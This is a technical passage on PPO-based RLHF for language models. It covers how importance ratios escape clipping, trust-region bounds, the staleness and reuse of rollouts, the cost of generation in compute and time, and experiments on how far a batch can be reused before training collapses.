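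Other tokens can also push a clipped ratio further outside the limits. Wang and colleagues prove that a small step will do this whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves the ratio outward. They found that this condition held for 25% to 45% of about a million samples from standard control tasks, depending on the task. With an upper limit of 1.2, ratios still exceeded 4 on almost every task. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) also reports ratios from about 0.007 to 4.48 on a simulated walking robot, with limits of 0.9 and 1.1. The range depended heavily on how many passes PPO made over each batch.

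Momentum can also keep pushing a token's probability ratio outward after PPO has clipped it. InstructGPT's optimiser, Adam, follows a running average of gradients that gives the newest gradient a weight of 10% and the previous average 90%. If Adam's rescaling is ignored, a gradient has only a tenth of its total effect in the step that computes it and the rest in later steps. InstructGPT also added gradients from ordinary text prediction at every minibatch to preserve the model's general abilities, and clipping does not restrict those gradients.

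Wang and colleagues propose reversing the gradient when a ratio leaves the clipping range, so that the objective pushes the ratio back. Standard PPO has no such term. It relies on clipping, small learning rates and frequent fresh batches to limit how far ratios drift, and only a fresh batch resets them all to 1.

### The case that clipping leaves open

PPO's clipping does not limit the gradient of a bad token that has become much more probable, however large its probability ratio. If the behaviour policy gave such a token a probability of 0.001 and the current policy gives it 0.05, the ratio is 50, and the token's gradient has 50 times the weight it would have had in a fresh batch.

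Tokens with very high ratios are rare. Ratios average 1 over tokens sampled from the old policy, so on average at most one sampled token in 50 can have a ratio of 50 or higher. When such a token's negative advantage is correct, a strong correction is also appropriate, because the policy has become much more likely to choose a bad token.

The correction does harm when the ratio or the advantage is wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a huge ratio may come from a numerical mismatch between the generation and training software, in which case the large gradient is an error. The advantage can be wrong in GRPO because it assigns one advantage to the whole response, so a useful token in a failed answer gets the same negative value as the mistake that ruined it. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues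 that PPO is less exposed to this problem because a value model that assigns credit accurately will rarely give a useful token a large negative advantage. PPO loses this protection if its value model is inaccurate.

A common fix is dual clipping, which *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced for a game-playing system trained on data from many policies. It adds a second limit $c$, greater than 1, for negative advantages. With $c=3$, a token with a negative advantage and a ratio above 3 has no gradient, so the bad tokens whose probability has risen most get no correction. *UP* (2026) describes this limit as a frequent addition to current training.

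### The trust region

PPO's band is a less compute-intensive substitute for an idea in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015). That paper examines how far a policy can move before data from the old policy becomes unreliable. It uses a surrogate, $L_\mu(\pi)$, which estimates the performance of a new policy $\pi$ from the choices of the old policy $\mu$, weighted by importance ratios. At $\pi=\mu$, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true performance $J$, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the policy.

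For larger steps, they prove that

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;L_\mu(\pi)-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the advantage, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The policy change $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance, over all contexts, between the two policies' next-token distributions. This distance is the amount of probability that must move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. If the surrogate rises by more than the subtracted term, the new policy is certain to be better than the old one. The trust region is the region around the old policy where the surrogate remains reliable.

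The possible error grows with the square of the policy change. It also grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. InstructGPT applied no discount, so $\gamma=1$ and the formula divides by zero. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens, in which the subtracted term is

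$$2R_{\max}\,T(T-1)\,\alpha^2,$$

with $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward in absolute value. Suppose that is 1 and the policy has moved at most one percentage point of probability at any token, so $\alpha=0.01$. The term is about 0.5 for a 50-token summary and about 200 for a 1,000-token answer. To bring it down to 0.01 at 1,000 tokens, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.00007.

Li and colleagues give a similar example. For a response of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token and a maximum reward of 1, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677. If the divergence over the whole response is 0.01, their tighter bounds reduce this to about 8, which is still far more than the range of the reward.

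These are worst-case figures. With a bound of 200, the theory gives no useful guarantee for an ordinary PPO update on a long response, though the surrogate's actual error could be below 0.2. In the 2015 paper, the penalty recommended by the theory would make steps very small, so the practical algorithm limits the average KL divergence instead. Enforcing that limit requires information about the curvature of the objective, which takes a lot of computation to obtain for large models. PPO drops the limit and uses ordinary gradient steps, with clipping to discourage large changes.

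The bound explains why long responses allow less sample reuse. Changing a token alters the context for every token after it, so *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shifts early in a response should be limited more tightly than shifts near the end, whereas PPO applies the same clipping range at every position.

### Why the ratio is a rough measure of change

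At a given context, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is half the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO uses only the value of $|\rho_t-1|$ for the one token that was sampled. Qi and colleagues call this a noisy single-sample estimate and show that it can be badly misleading when the vocabulary is large.

If a good token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the probability has risen by only about one percentage point. If a bad token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808, which is inside the band of 0.8 to 1.2, so PPO keeps pushing it down even after a drop of 19 percentage points. The upper limit never applies to a token that starts above 0.833, because its probability cannot rise by 20%. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two policies can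 grow without limit while the sampled token's ratio stays inside the band, because some other token's probability can fall to zero.

For language models, the clipping range is also wide compared with how much token probabilities typically change. Clipping figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest that a typical token's probability changed by about 1.5% on fairly fresh data. On such data, most tokens stay well within a 20% limit, and clipping mainly affects unusual tokens, many of which are improbable and have widely varying probability ratios. Clipping limits some large changes, but it does not control the distance between policies that the theory is about.

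Several groups have therefore proposed other rules. Qi and colleagues limit an estimate of the distance between the two policies, such as the change in the sampled token's probability, instead of the ratio. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several distance measures and ways of estimating them. The best combination raised average scores by 50% on mathematics and 14% on coding, relative to standard clipping. Li and colleagues object that ignoring individual tokens does not bring the two policies closer together, so the guarantee still does not hold. They drop a whole response if any of its tokens shows too large a divergence. This safeguard is stricter, but it discards more of the sampled data that repeated updates are meant to save.

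These results come from tasks with verifiable rewards, and most are comparisons against GRPO. The arithmetic about rare and common tokens applies equally to PPO with a reward model, but the size of the gain may differ because a policy that can improve faster can also exploit a flawed reward model faster.

### Repeated updates as biased gradient steps

The trust-region bound treats a whole cycle of updates as a single change to the policy. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt et al., 2026) instead analyses the updates one at a time. The first update from a batch follows an ordinary policy gradient, and each later update follows an approximation to one. The paper proves that the error in the approximate gradient is at most a constant, $R$, times the distance the parameters have moved since the policy generated the batch.

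Suppose training uses $C$ batches, takes $K$ updates from each, and has a learning rate of $\eta$. With exact gradients and a small enough learning rate, the smallest squared gradient reached during training is at most

$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{CK\eta}\;+\;\frac{(K-1)(2K-1)}{6}\,(\eta R G)^2,$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the initial gap to the best possible performance and $G$ limits the size of each gradient. A squared gradient near zero means that small changes no longer improve the policy. The left-hand term falls as $K$ rises, because extra updates make progress without new data. The right-hand term is zero at $K=1$ and then grows roughly with $K^2$, because each update starts further from the policy that generated the batch.

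Minimising a slightly looser version of this bound shows that the best number of updates per batch, $K$, is proportional to $1/\eta$ and to $C^{-1/3}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ is the number of fresh batches. Halving the learning rate doubles the best $K$, so the distance the policy moves matters rather than the number of updates itself. With eight times as many fresh batches, the best $K$ halves. Heavy reuse therefore makes most sense when generating samples is the bottleneck.

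Döring and colleagues also prove a version of their result for sampled data, with several passes over a reshuffled batch. It contains two error terms that extra passes cannot reduce. One comes from the noise in a finite batch and shrinks only when the batch grows. The other comes from errors in the advantage estimates.

The proof justifies repeated updates more firmly than the 2017 paper did. It supports moderate reuse in principle, but $K$ still has to be chosen by experiment. Döring and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are huge. Their proof also assumes bounded errors in the advantage estimates, omits the KL penalty, and uses a simplified clipping rule that removes the gradient outside the band regardless of the advantage's sign.

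### Sample reuse and staleness

Taking several updates from one batch can involve both sample reuse and staleness. Sample reuse is the number of updates that use the same rollout. Staleness is the number of updates between generating a rollout and training on it. Splitting the batch into minibatches creates only staleness, while making repeated passes over it (epochs) creates both.

Under InstructGPT's published settings, rollouts became stale even though none were reused. Training made one pass over each batch of 512 rollouts, in eight minibatches of 64, so each rollout was used in exactly one update. By the time the policy trained on the last minibatch, it had been updated seven times since generating the batch. The average across all rollouts was 3.5 updates.

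The table compares this with other ways of using the same 512 rollouts.

| Passes | Minibatches per pass | Updates from the batch | Uses of each rollout | Staleness at the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (InstructGPT) | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 31 |

Four passes over the undivided batch use each rollout four times, yet the data never gets as old as InstructGPT's. The number of times a sample is used and its age are separate quantities, so a claim that PPO uses each sample once, or that it trains only on current data, may hold for only one of them.

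Staleness and reuse also cause different problems. Stale text comes from a different distribution than the current policy's, and importance ratios partly correct for this. Reuse adds a statistical problem that ratios cannot fix. When InstructGPT's policy reached the eighth minibatch, none of those 64 rollouts had influenced its parameters, so they gave independent evidence about which responses were good. On a second pass, the policy has already adapted to the same rollouts, so if one scored high by luck, the second pass reinforces it again. Because of this dependence, Döring and colleagues needed a separate proof for sampled data.

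Staleness alone is enough to make clipping necessary. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba trained a 30-billion-parameter model with group-based advantages and no value model. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with importance correction was the most stable method they tried. When they split each batch into several updates, training needed both clipping and a fix specific to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. *BAPO* (2025) reports that, in GRPO training, greater staleness led to more clipped tokens, a faster loss of variety in the policy's choices, and less stable training. Clipping limits the harm from stale data, but clipped tokens contribute nothing to an update, so the policy learns less from data as it ages.

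### Advantages age as well

PPO computes advantages before the first update on a batch and reuses them until the batch is finished. Importance ratios change how much each token counts, but not its advantage.

Suppose a policy answering a sum guesses half the time and works through the calculation the other half. Guessing succeeds 40% of the time and calculating only 30%, because the policy often makes mistakes in the steps. With a reward of 1 for success, the average reward is 0.35, so the decision to calculate has an advantage of −0.05. Training on early minibatches then reduces these mistakes, and calculating now succeeds 50% of the time. The decision to calculate now has an advantage of +0.05, but the stored advantage is still −0.05, so later minibatches continue to push the policy away from calculating.

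A change that large is unlikely within seven small updates. The advantages that change sign will mostly be those that were already close to zero, and these have little influence on the gradient. The risk grows with more passes and higher learning rates, as it does for the ratios.

The value model is another source of staleness in PPO. Because the advantage estimate discounts prediction errors at later tokens, the reward model's score has a weight of only 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end at $\lambda=0.95$. For most tokens in a long response, the score affects the advantage almost entirely through the value model's predictions at the tokens in between.

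When the value model scores a new batch, it has been trained only on responses generated by earlier policies. Its value estimates are therefore slightly out of date even for the first update, when the rollouts are still fresh. Recomputing the estimates before each pass over the batch would bring them up to date, but it would require another forward pass through the value model, and the responses would still be continued as the old policy generated them. GRPO avoids outdated value estimates by comparing each response with others from the same batch, but its advantages also become outdated once the updates begin.

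## What generating fresh samples costs

PPO can make a few updates from each batch of rollouts before it has to generate another. How wasteful this is depends on which resource is scarce: people's time, responses, computation or hardware hours. Researchers use "efficiency" to refer to all four, and a method can save one while using more of another.

### Four measures of efficiency

Efficiency per human label is how much a policy improves for each human judgement. PPO does well on this measure because the reward model can score any number of new responses without further labels, although its scores become less reliable as the policy drifts.

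Efficiency per rollout, which reinforcement learning researchers usually call sample efficiency, is the improvement from each response the policy generates. PPO's practice of discarding batches looks worse on this measure than on any other.

Efficiency per unit of arithmetic is the improvement divided by the number of additions and multiplications performed by all models. Efficiency per hour is the improvement divided by elapsed time on given hardware, including idle processor time. For a team renting its hardware, efficiency per hour is the measure most closely tied to rental cost.

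A method can easily improve on one of these measures without improving on the others. Faster generation software only saves hours. PODS, a method for tasks with verifiable rewards, generates more responses than it trains on and drops the less informative ones. Despite the extra rollouts, it reached its peak accuracy at least 1.7 times sooner, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026). Of the 80 methods the survey compares, 50 are reported only to run faster, 17 only to learn better from the same work, and 12 to do both.

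One survey covering reasoning tasks proposes comparing methods by the compute they need to reach a set quality on held-out tasks, preferably measured in processor hours. It also recommends plotting this compute at several levels of quality, since a method can lead early in training and fall behind later. The proposal also suits PPO-based RLHF, as long as quality isn't measured by the reward model's score, which the policy may have learned to exploit.

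### Counting the arithmetic

A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to process one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about three times as many, $6N$, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice the work of the forward pass. These estimates leave out the attention mechanism, which needs more computation as the text gets longer.

The following count per token assumes that all four models in PPO-based RLHF are the same size and that training makes one pass over each batch.

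| Stage | Models | Operations per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Policy | $2N$ | 10% |
| Scoring | Reward, reference and value models | $6N$ | 30% |
| Training | Policy and value model | $12N$ | 60% |

Generation accounts for only a tenth of the total, and the value model accounts for 40%. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the value model doubles the computation in the training stage.

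Generation takes a larger share of the compute when the reward and value models are small. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft RLHF system that paired policies of up to 66 billion parameters with a reward model of 350 million. The small models add little compute, which leaves $2N$ for generation, $2N$ for the reference model and $6N$ for training the policy. Generation is therefore a fifth of the total, which matches the paper's figure of about 20%. The share is 19% for InstructGPT's largest policy, which had 175 billion parameters against 6 billion for its reward and value models. A GRPO run with an answer checker and a reference model is within about a point of that, because it has no reward or value model.

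### Why generation is slow

A language model generates a response one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the GPU (the processor that runs the model) has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. An A100, a GPU common in early RLHF systems, reads about 2 terabytes per second, so it needs about 7 milliseconds to read the parameters once. At full speed, it could do the arithmetic for one token in less than 0.05 milliseconds.

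A 256-token response therefore takes at least 1.8 seconds to generate, and the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time. A reward model of the same size can score the finished response in about 12 milliseconds because it processes all 256 tokens together, reading its parameters only once.

Generating many responses at once helps because each reading of the parameters serves all of them. On these figures, a GPU would need about 150 responses in parallel before arithmetic became the limit, but it usually runs out of memory first. For each response, the GPU stores intermediate results for every token so far, which take up about half a megabyte per token in Llama 2 7B. A 2,000-token response therefore takes up a gigabyte, and an A100 with 80 gigabytes has room for about 60 of them beside the parameters. The GPU also has to read these stored results again for each new token, and responses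 cannot share them.

PPO worsens the memory shortage because it has to keep three models in memory besides the one generating samples. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, argue that systems that keep all four models on the same GPUs leave too little memory for large generation batches. OpenRLHF spreads the models over separate GPUs.

Long responses cause a further delay because, in ordinary synchronous training, the update cannot start until every response in the batch is finished. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread in lengths by generating four responses to each of a set of mathematics problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. More than half ended within a few thousand tokens, but a long tail ran close to the limit. If half of a batch finishes by token 3,000 and one response continues to token 16,000, at least half of the batch's capacity is idle for about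 four-fifths of the token steps. The late steps are not much faster than the early ones, because the GPU still reads every parameter to extend that one response.

*OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same unevenness in PPO-based RLHF, with GPU use below 40% during generation on three types of GPU. Software agents widen the spread further. NVIDIA (2026), which offers software for this problem, points out that one coding rollout can involve exploring a repository, editing files and running tests, so GPUs with equal numbers of rollouts do not have equal amounts of work.

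### Measured shares of training time

Early RLHF systems already spent much of their time generating samples. Yao and colleagues found that generation took most of each iteration with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Their standard benchmark used prompts and responses of only 256 tokens each. Hu and colleagues found that generation took 80% of the time for Llama 2 7B on A100s.

They also timed how long their own system and their tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat took to train for one pass on 1,024 prompts. Both ran PPO with a reward model on A800 GPUs.

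| Llama 2 policy | GPUs | OpenRLHF: generation / total | Share | DeepSpeed-Chat: generation / total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 263 s / 471 s | 56% | 590 s / 855 s | 69% |
| 13B | 32 | 372 s / 609 s | 61% | 1,147 s / 1,529 s | 75% |
| 34B | 32 | 721 s / 1,526 s | 47% | 1,736 s / 3,635 s | 48% |
| 70B | 32 | 2,253 s / 4,489 s | 50% | 3,473 s / 10,407 s | 33% |

The method is the same in every row, so the differences within a row come from software and from how each system divides the GPUs. Generation's share of the time can also be low because the other stages are slow. DeepSpeed-Chat has its lowest share, 33%, at 70 billion parameters, where generation took 1.5 times as long as in OpenRLHF, but scoring took six times as long and training twice as long.

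After each round of training, the system also has to copy the updated parameters to the software that generates fresh samples. The shares above leave out this time. At 70 billion parameters, copying took 112 seconds in OpenRLHF (2% of the total) and 1,158 seconds in DeepSpeed-Chat (11%).

The highest estimates of generation's share of training time come from recent work on reasoning. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on OpenRLHF for a share of over 90%, which they did not measure in their own runs. Gholipour and colleagues collect estimates of about 70%, 85% and over 90% from earlier papers, and APRIL is one of two sources for the last. In their own synchronous runs, generation took 49% of the time on a workload with fairly short responses and 58% on a variant with long chains of reasoning. These averages cover only the first 60 training steps, and response lengths often change later.

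These reasoning figures probably overstate generation's share of run time in PPO-based RLHF, even at equal response length, because most reasoning runs use GRPO, which requires less computation after generation. If a GRPO run with a reference model spends 90% of its time generating, the other 10% covers $8N$ operations per token. Adding a reward model and a value model of the same size raises that to $18N$, and if time grows in proportion, generation's share falls to 80%. Preference training also tends to use shorter responses. Most direct measurements of PPO fall between one half and four-fifths, and 90% is plausible for long reasoning.

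### Saving time without reusing samples

If much of the time spent generating samples is waiting, better scheduling can recover some of it. Yan and colleagues designed OPPO to overlap stages of PPO-based RLHF that normally run one after another, without changing PPO's learning rule.

Within an iteration, OPPO sends the policy's unfinished responses to the reward model in chunks. The reward model processes each chunk while the policy generates the next, so only the last chunk is left to process when the response ends. The score is still based on the complete response, and the overlap does not change the gradient. Very large chunks leave little work to overlap, and very small ones make the models compete for the GPU, so OPPO periodically tries a few sizes, such as 128, 256 and 512 tokens, and keeps the fastest.

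OPPO also starts a few more responses than the batch needs. It updates the policy as soon as enough of them have finished, then continues the unfinished ones in the next iteration, so long responses are delayed rather than discarded. A response that spans an update comes partly from an older version of the policy, so this half of the method makes the samples slightly less fresh. OPPO limits this effect by carrying over fewer responses as the reward levels off.

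A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on Stack Exchange questions and answers reached a reward of 4.17 in 2,300 minutes with OPPO and in 4,300 minutes with TRL, a widely used training library. A 3-billion-parameter policy reached 5.12 in 5,200 minutes with OPPO and in 13,000 with TRL. Across four combinations of model and task, including mathematics and code, the speed-up ranged from 1.8 to 2.8 times, averaged over five runs. The reward curves nearly coincided when plotted against training steps, so OPPO shortens training time while the reward gained per rollout stays about the same.

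It is less clear how much of this a well-tuned system would gain. Yan and colleagues compared OPPO only with TRL, and in the Stack Exchange experiments they used one of the eight GPUs for scoring, which may have made the wait for the reward model unusually long. The choice of baseline can also change the measured speedup. Gholipour and colleagues show that another system, StreamRL, was up to 2.12 times as fast as one baseline but at most 1.41 times as fast as another.

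APRIL carries over unfinished responses when training on mathematics with GRPO and similar methods. It requests 512 responses, stops when 256 are complete and resumes the rest in the next iteration. With Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and a limit of 16,384 tokens, it generated 24% to 44% more tokens per second under GRPO, but only 8% to 11% more under DAPO, a GRPO variant. About 40% of the tokens in a typical batch were left over from earlier iterations, and accuracy did not fall. These gains apply only to generation. A 44% gain makes training as a whole 1.38 times as fast if generation takes 90% of the time, and 1.18 times as fast if it takes 50%.

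### The most that reuse could save

Using each batch several times is the more direct way to generate less. Let $g$ be the share of an iteration that goes to work needed once per batch. Most of that is generation, though scoring and copying parameters belong there too, because the program stores the scores along with the text. The remaining $1-g$ is one training pass over the batch. If PPO makes $K$ updates with each batch, every one using the whole batch, an update takes $g/K+1-g$ on average instead of 1. The speed-up is therefore at most

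$$\frac{1}{g/K+1-g}.$$

With $g=0.8$ and $K=4$, this is $1/(0.2+0.2)=2.5$. InstructGPT made eight updates per batch, but each used a different eighth of the rollouts, so by this calculation they did not reduce the amount of generation needed.

| Share of time needed once per batch | 2 updates | 4 updates | 8 updates | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 64% (OpenRLHF, 7B) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
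| 80% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 |

Even unlimited reuse only doubles the speed of a system that spends half its time on training passes. Faster generation and better scheduling lower the ceiling on the speedup from reuse, because they cut the time that reuse would save. For example, if better software halves generation time, $g$ falls from 0.8 to 0.67 and the ceiling at four updates falls from 2.5 to 2.0.

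The ceiling assumes that a repeated update teaches the policy as much as an update on fresh data, which is optimistic given the bias and the repeated noise that reuse brings. Suppose a repeated update is worth a fraction $v$ of a fresh one. A batch used $K$ times then gives the benefit of $1+(K-1)v$ fresh updates and takes $g+K(1-g)$ units of time, so the speed-up is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)v}{g+K(1-g)}.$$

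This exceeds 1 exactly when $v>1-g$. At $g=0.8$, reuse saves time as long as a repeated update is worth more than a fifth of a fresh one.

The threshold is higher when counting arithmetic operations, because generation and scoring make up 40% of the total and a repeated update must be worth more than 60% of a fresh one. Reusing a batch can therefore save hours while wasting computation. Suppose training needs 100 batches if it uses each once, or 40 if it uses each four times, which corresponds to $v=0.5$. Each batch takes 8 minutes to generate and 2 minutes per training pass.

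| | 100 batches, used once | 40 batches, used four times |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The same | The same |
| Rollouts, at 512 per batch | 51,200 | 20,480 |
| Time | 1,000 minutes | 640 minutes |
| Arithmetic, in units of $N$ per token of one batch | 2,000 | 2,240 |

Sample reuse cuts rollouts by 60% and time by 36%, but it increases arithmetic by 12%. Reporting only the number of rollouts would considerably overstate the benefit of reuse.

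### From a small expense to the largest one

When PPO-based RLHF was new, none of this took much compute relative to the rest of a model's training. Ouyang and colleagues put the PPO stage for their 175-billion-parameter model at 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). That was 1.6% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pre-train GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days.

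Sampling was probably a small part even of the 60 petaflop/s-days, which also covered the ordinary text prediction that the team mixed into PPO. If the 256,000 prompts and responses averaged 1,000 tokens per pair, a generous estimate, the PPO loop itself would have needed about 5 petaflop/s-days and generation about 1. These figures measure arithmetic rather than time, and generation would have taken a larger share of the hours. Still, the team had just pre-trained GPT-3 and had little reason to economise on rollouts.

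In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) says that reinforcement learning on balance now uses more compute than pre-training, much of it to generate rollouts. By his figures, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about 5% as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. He estimates that Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, used about four times as many for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, though he had to guess the number of GPUs used in pre-training.

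*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that the American company Reflection markets as finishing tasks in fewer tokens than models of similar size. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs of the same type for four weeks. Reinforcement learning therefore took about 7.1 million GPU-hours and pre-training fewer than 4.1 million, a ratio of at least 1.7.

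Measuring in GPU-hours favours this conclusion because GPUs do less arithmetic per hour while generating, as Lambert notes. At a ratio of 1.7 reinforcement learning GPU-hours to each pre-training GPU-hour, pre-training would still account for more of Beam's arithmetic if the GPUs worked at less than 59% of their pre-training rate during reinforcement learning. Most of this growth is also not RLHF. Lambert describes current large runs as training agents across about a million task environments, which is very different from using a reward model to score short answers.

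Beam's run produced more than 100 million rollouts, about 400 times as many as InstructGPT's, and used up to four GPU-minutes per rollout. If generation took 70% of that time, it used about 5 million GPU-hours, more than all of Beam's pre-training.

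## How often a rollout can be reused

Reusing a batch saves time only if the repeated updates still improve the policy enough. In some experiments, repeated updates work about as well as updates on fresh samples, but in others they ruin the policy.

A training program can reuse rollouts by making extra passes over the newest batch before generating another, or by keeping older batches in a replay buffer and mixing them with new ones. Extra passes repeatedly fit the policy to the same responses, while replay gives it more varied but partly older data.

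### Extra passes in a video game and a toy language task

OpenAI ran an early large-scale test of sample reuse while using PPO to train a system to play Dota 2, a team video game. Some machines played the game and sent the data to a buffer, and others drew training batches from it. The team defined sample reuse as the rate at which training used data divided by the rate at which play produced it, so a value of 2 means the average sample was used in two updates.

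The team trained smaller versions of the system for about a week each, changing only how many times each sample was used. Using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the system from becoming competent. The final system used each sample about once.

This comparison measures updates, not games. If training takes twice as many updates, a reuse of 2 requires as much play in total as using each sample once, because each update needs half as much new play. A reuse of 3 requires about two-thirds as much. Moderate reuse therefore reduced the number of games by at most a third, while doubling the training computation.

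A later result for language models looks much more favorable to reuse. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on comparisons from a synthetic task in which shorter responses were better, then ran PPO against it. This was PPO-based RLHF with a very simple preference. At equal numbers of gradient steps, making eight passes over each batch worked about as well as making one, so the eight-pass run should have needed only about an eighth as many responses.

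Tajwar and colleagues also tested best-of-N training, in which the policy generates several responses to a prompt and learns to imitate the highest-scoring one. Two passes over the same responses worked better than one, but further passes made the results worse. The researchers attribute the difference from PPO to PPO's correction for old data: once the policy has moved far from a sample, PPO largely stops learning from it. Best-of-N has no such correction, so extra passes keep pulling the policy back toward the earlier version that generated the responses, and it explores less.

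Clipping can explain why PPO tolerated more reuse than best-of-N, but it doesn't explain the different result in Dota 2, where PPO also used clipping. Differences between the tasks probably account for much of the disagreement. Almost every response in the length task trains the model to stop sooner, so a new batch adds little. A Dota 2 game can last tens of thousands of steps, and a batch covers only a small part of what can happen. Repeated training on that batch reinforces whatever happened to work in those games. OpenAI also ran its test early in training, when the system was still learning to play, whereas the language model could already write and needed only to change the length of its answers.

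Another of Tajwar's experiments supports the idea that how much the policy must change matters. With a single pass over each batch, larger batches made the data staler. This slowed PPO when the best length was rare under the starting model, but hardly mattered when that length was already typical. The experiment also gives reason for caution about the eight-pass result. With batches of 256 responses split into minibatches of 64, the data was at most three updates old, yet PPO still slowed on the length task. Eight passes made the data older than that and did no harm. PPO's correction was active in both cases, so it does not fully explain the difference.

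### Four passes with GRPO

On harder tasks, extra passes over a batch can help at first and then cause performance to collapse. In *When to Stop Reusing*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and verifiable rewards to train Qwen models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, household chores in a text simulation, shopping in a simulated online store, and questions that required searching. With four updates per batch, the models learned faster early on than with one, but their performance then fell sharply, often before reaching the final level of the runs with one update per batch.

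Miao and colleagues attribute the collapse to rare tokens. A small change in the policy can make a rare token's ratio very large, and clipping does not limit the resulting gradient when the advantage is negative. These large gradients change parameters that other tokens share, which can raise the ratios of more rare tokens, and a few of them come to dominate the update until training moves to a fresh batch.

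The damage shows up in the output layer, which turns the model's last internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the six models the team examined, this layer's weights began to change abruptly as performance fell, while the layers below it stayed stable. Runs that used each rollout only once never showed this abrupt change, even over full training, so the number of updates alone does not explain it.

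The mathematics gives a reason for the location. For a sampled token $a$ with importance ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, the error signal at the output scores is

$$E=\rho A\,(e_a-\pi),$$

where $e_a$ is a vector with a 1 for the sampled token and zeros elsewhere, and $\pi$ is the vector of current probabilities. The output layer receives $E$ directly. Earlier layers receive it only after the network has passed it backward through the layers in between, which weakens it. The paper proves that the squared gradient of an earlier layer is at most

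$$\frac{C}{(1-\pi(a))^2}$$

times that of the output layer. The constant $C$ was below 0.1 at the median in models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. For a rare token, $1-\pi(a)$ is almost 1, so earlier layers typically get less than a tenth of the squared gradient. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the bound is 100 times looser and says little.

A second theorem connects the output layer's gradient $G$ to the spread of the ratios:

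$$\|G\|^2\le c\,(1+\chi^2),$$

where $1+\chi^2$ is the average squared ratio in the batch and $c$ depends on the largest advantages and internal activations. The average squared ratio also determines the effective sample size over tokens. If $G$ becomes large enough while $c$ stays about the same, the ratios must have spread. The reverse does not follow, since ratios can spread without producing a large gradient.

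The evidence for monitoring this gradient is therefore mainly experimental. When the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed on mathematics, its output-layer gradient spiked. The KL divergence from the behaviour policy, the share of clipped tokens and the gradient of the whole network gave no clear signal.

### A rule for stopping

Miao and colleagues use this signal to decide when to stop reusing a batch. At each update, the training program computes the squared size of the output layer's gradient and its increase since the previous update. It then standardises the increase by subtracting the recent average increase and dividing by the recent standard deviation. If the result exceeds a threshold, the program discards the gradient before it reaches the optimiser, whose running averages would otherwise carry it into later steps. It also replaces the batch with a new one. If the threshold is never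 exceeded, the program makes up to four updates on the batch.

The chosen thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0 are low for an alarm. If the increases followed a normal distribution, about 31% of harmless updates would exceed a threshold of 0.5. The method therefore works more like frequent early stopping than like a detector of rare emergencies. This caution has little downside, since stopping too early only loses a few repeated updates, while stopping too late can damage the policy.

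The next table gives the factor by which the rule reduced the rollouts and time needed to match the final performance of single-use training.

| Task | 4B model: rollouts | 4B model: time | 7B model: rollouts | 7B model: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.64 | 1.45 | 2.93 | 1.37 |
| Household chores | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.17 | 1.90 |
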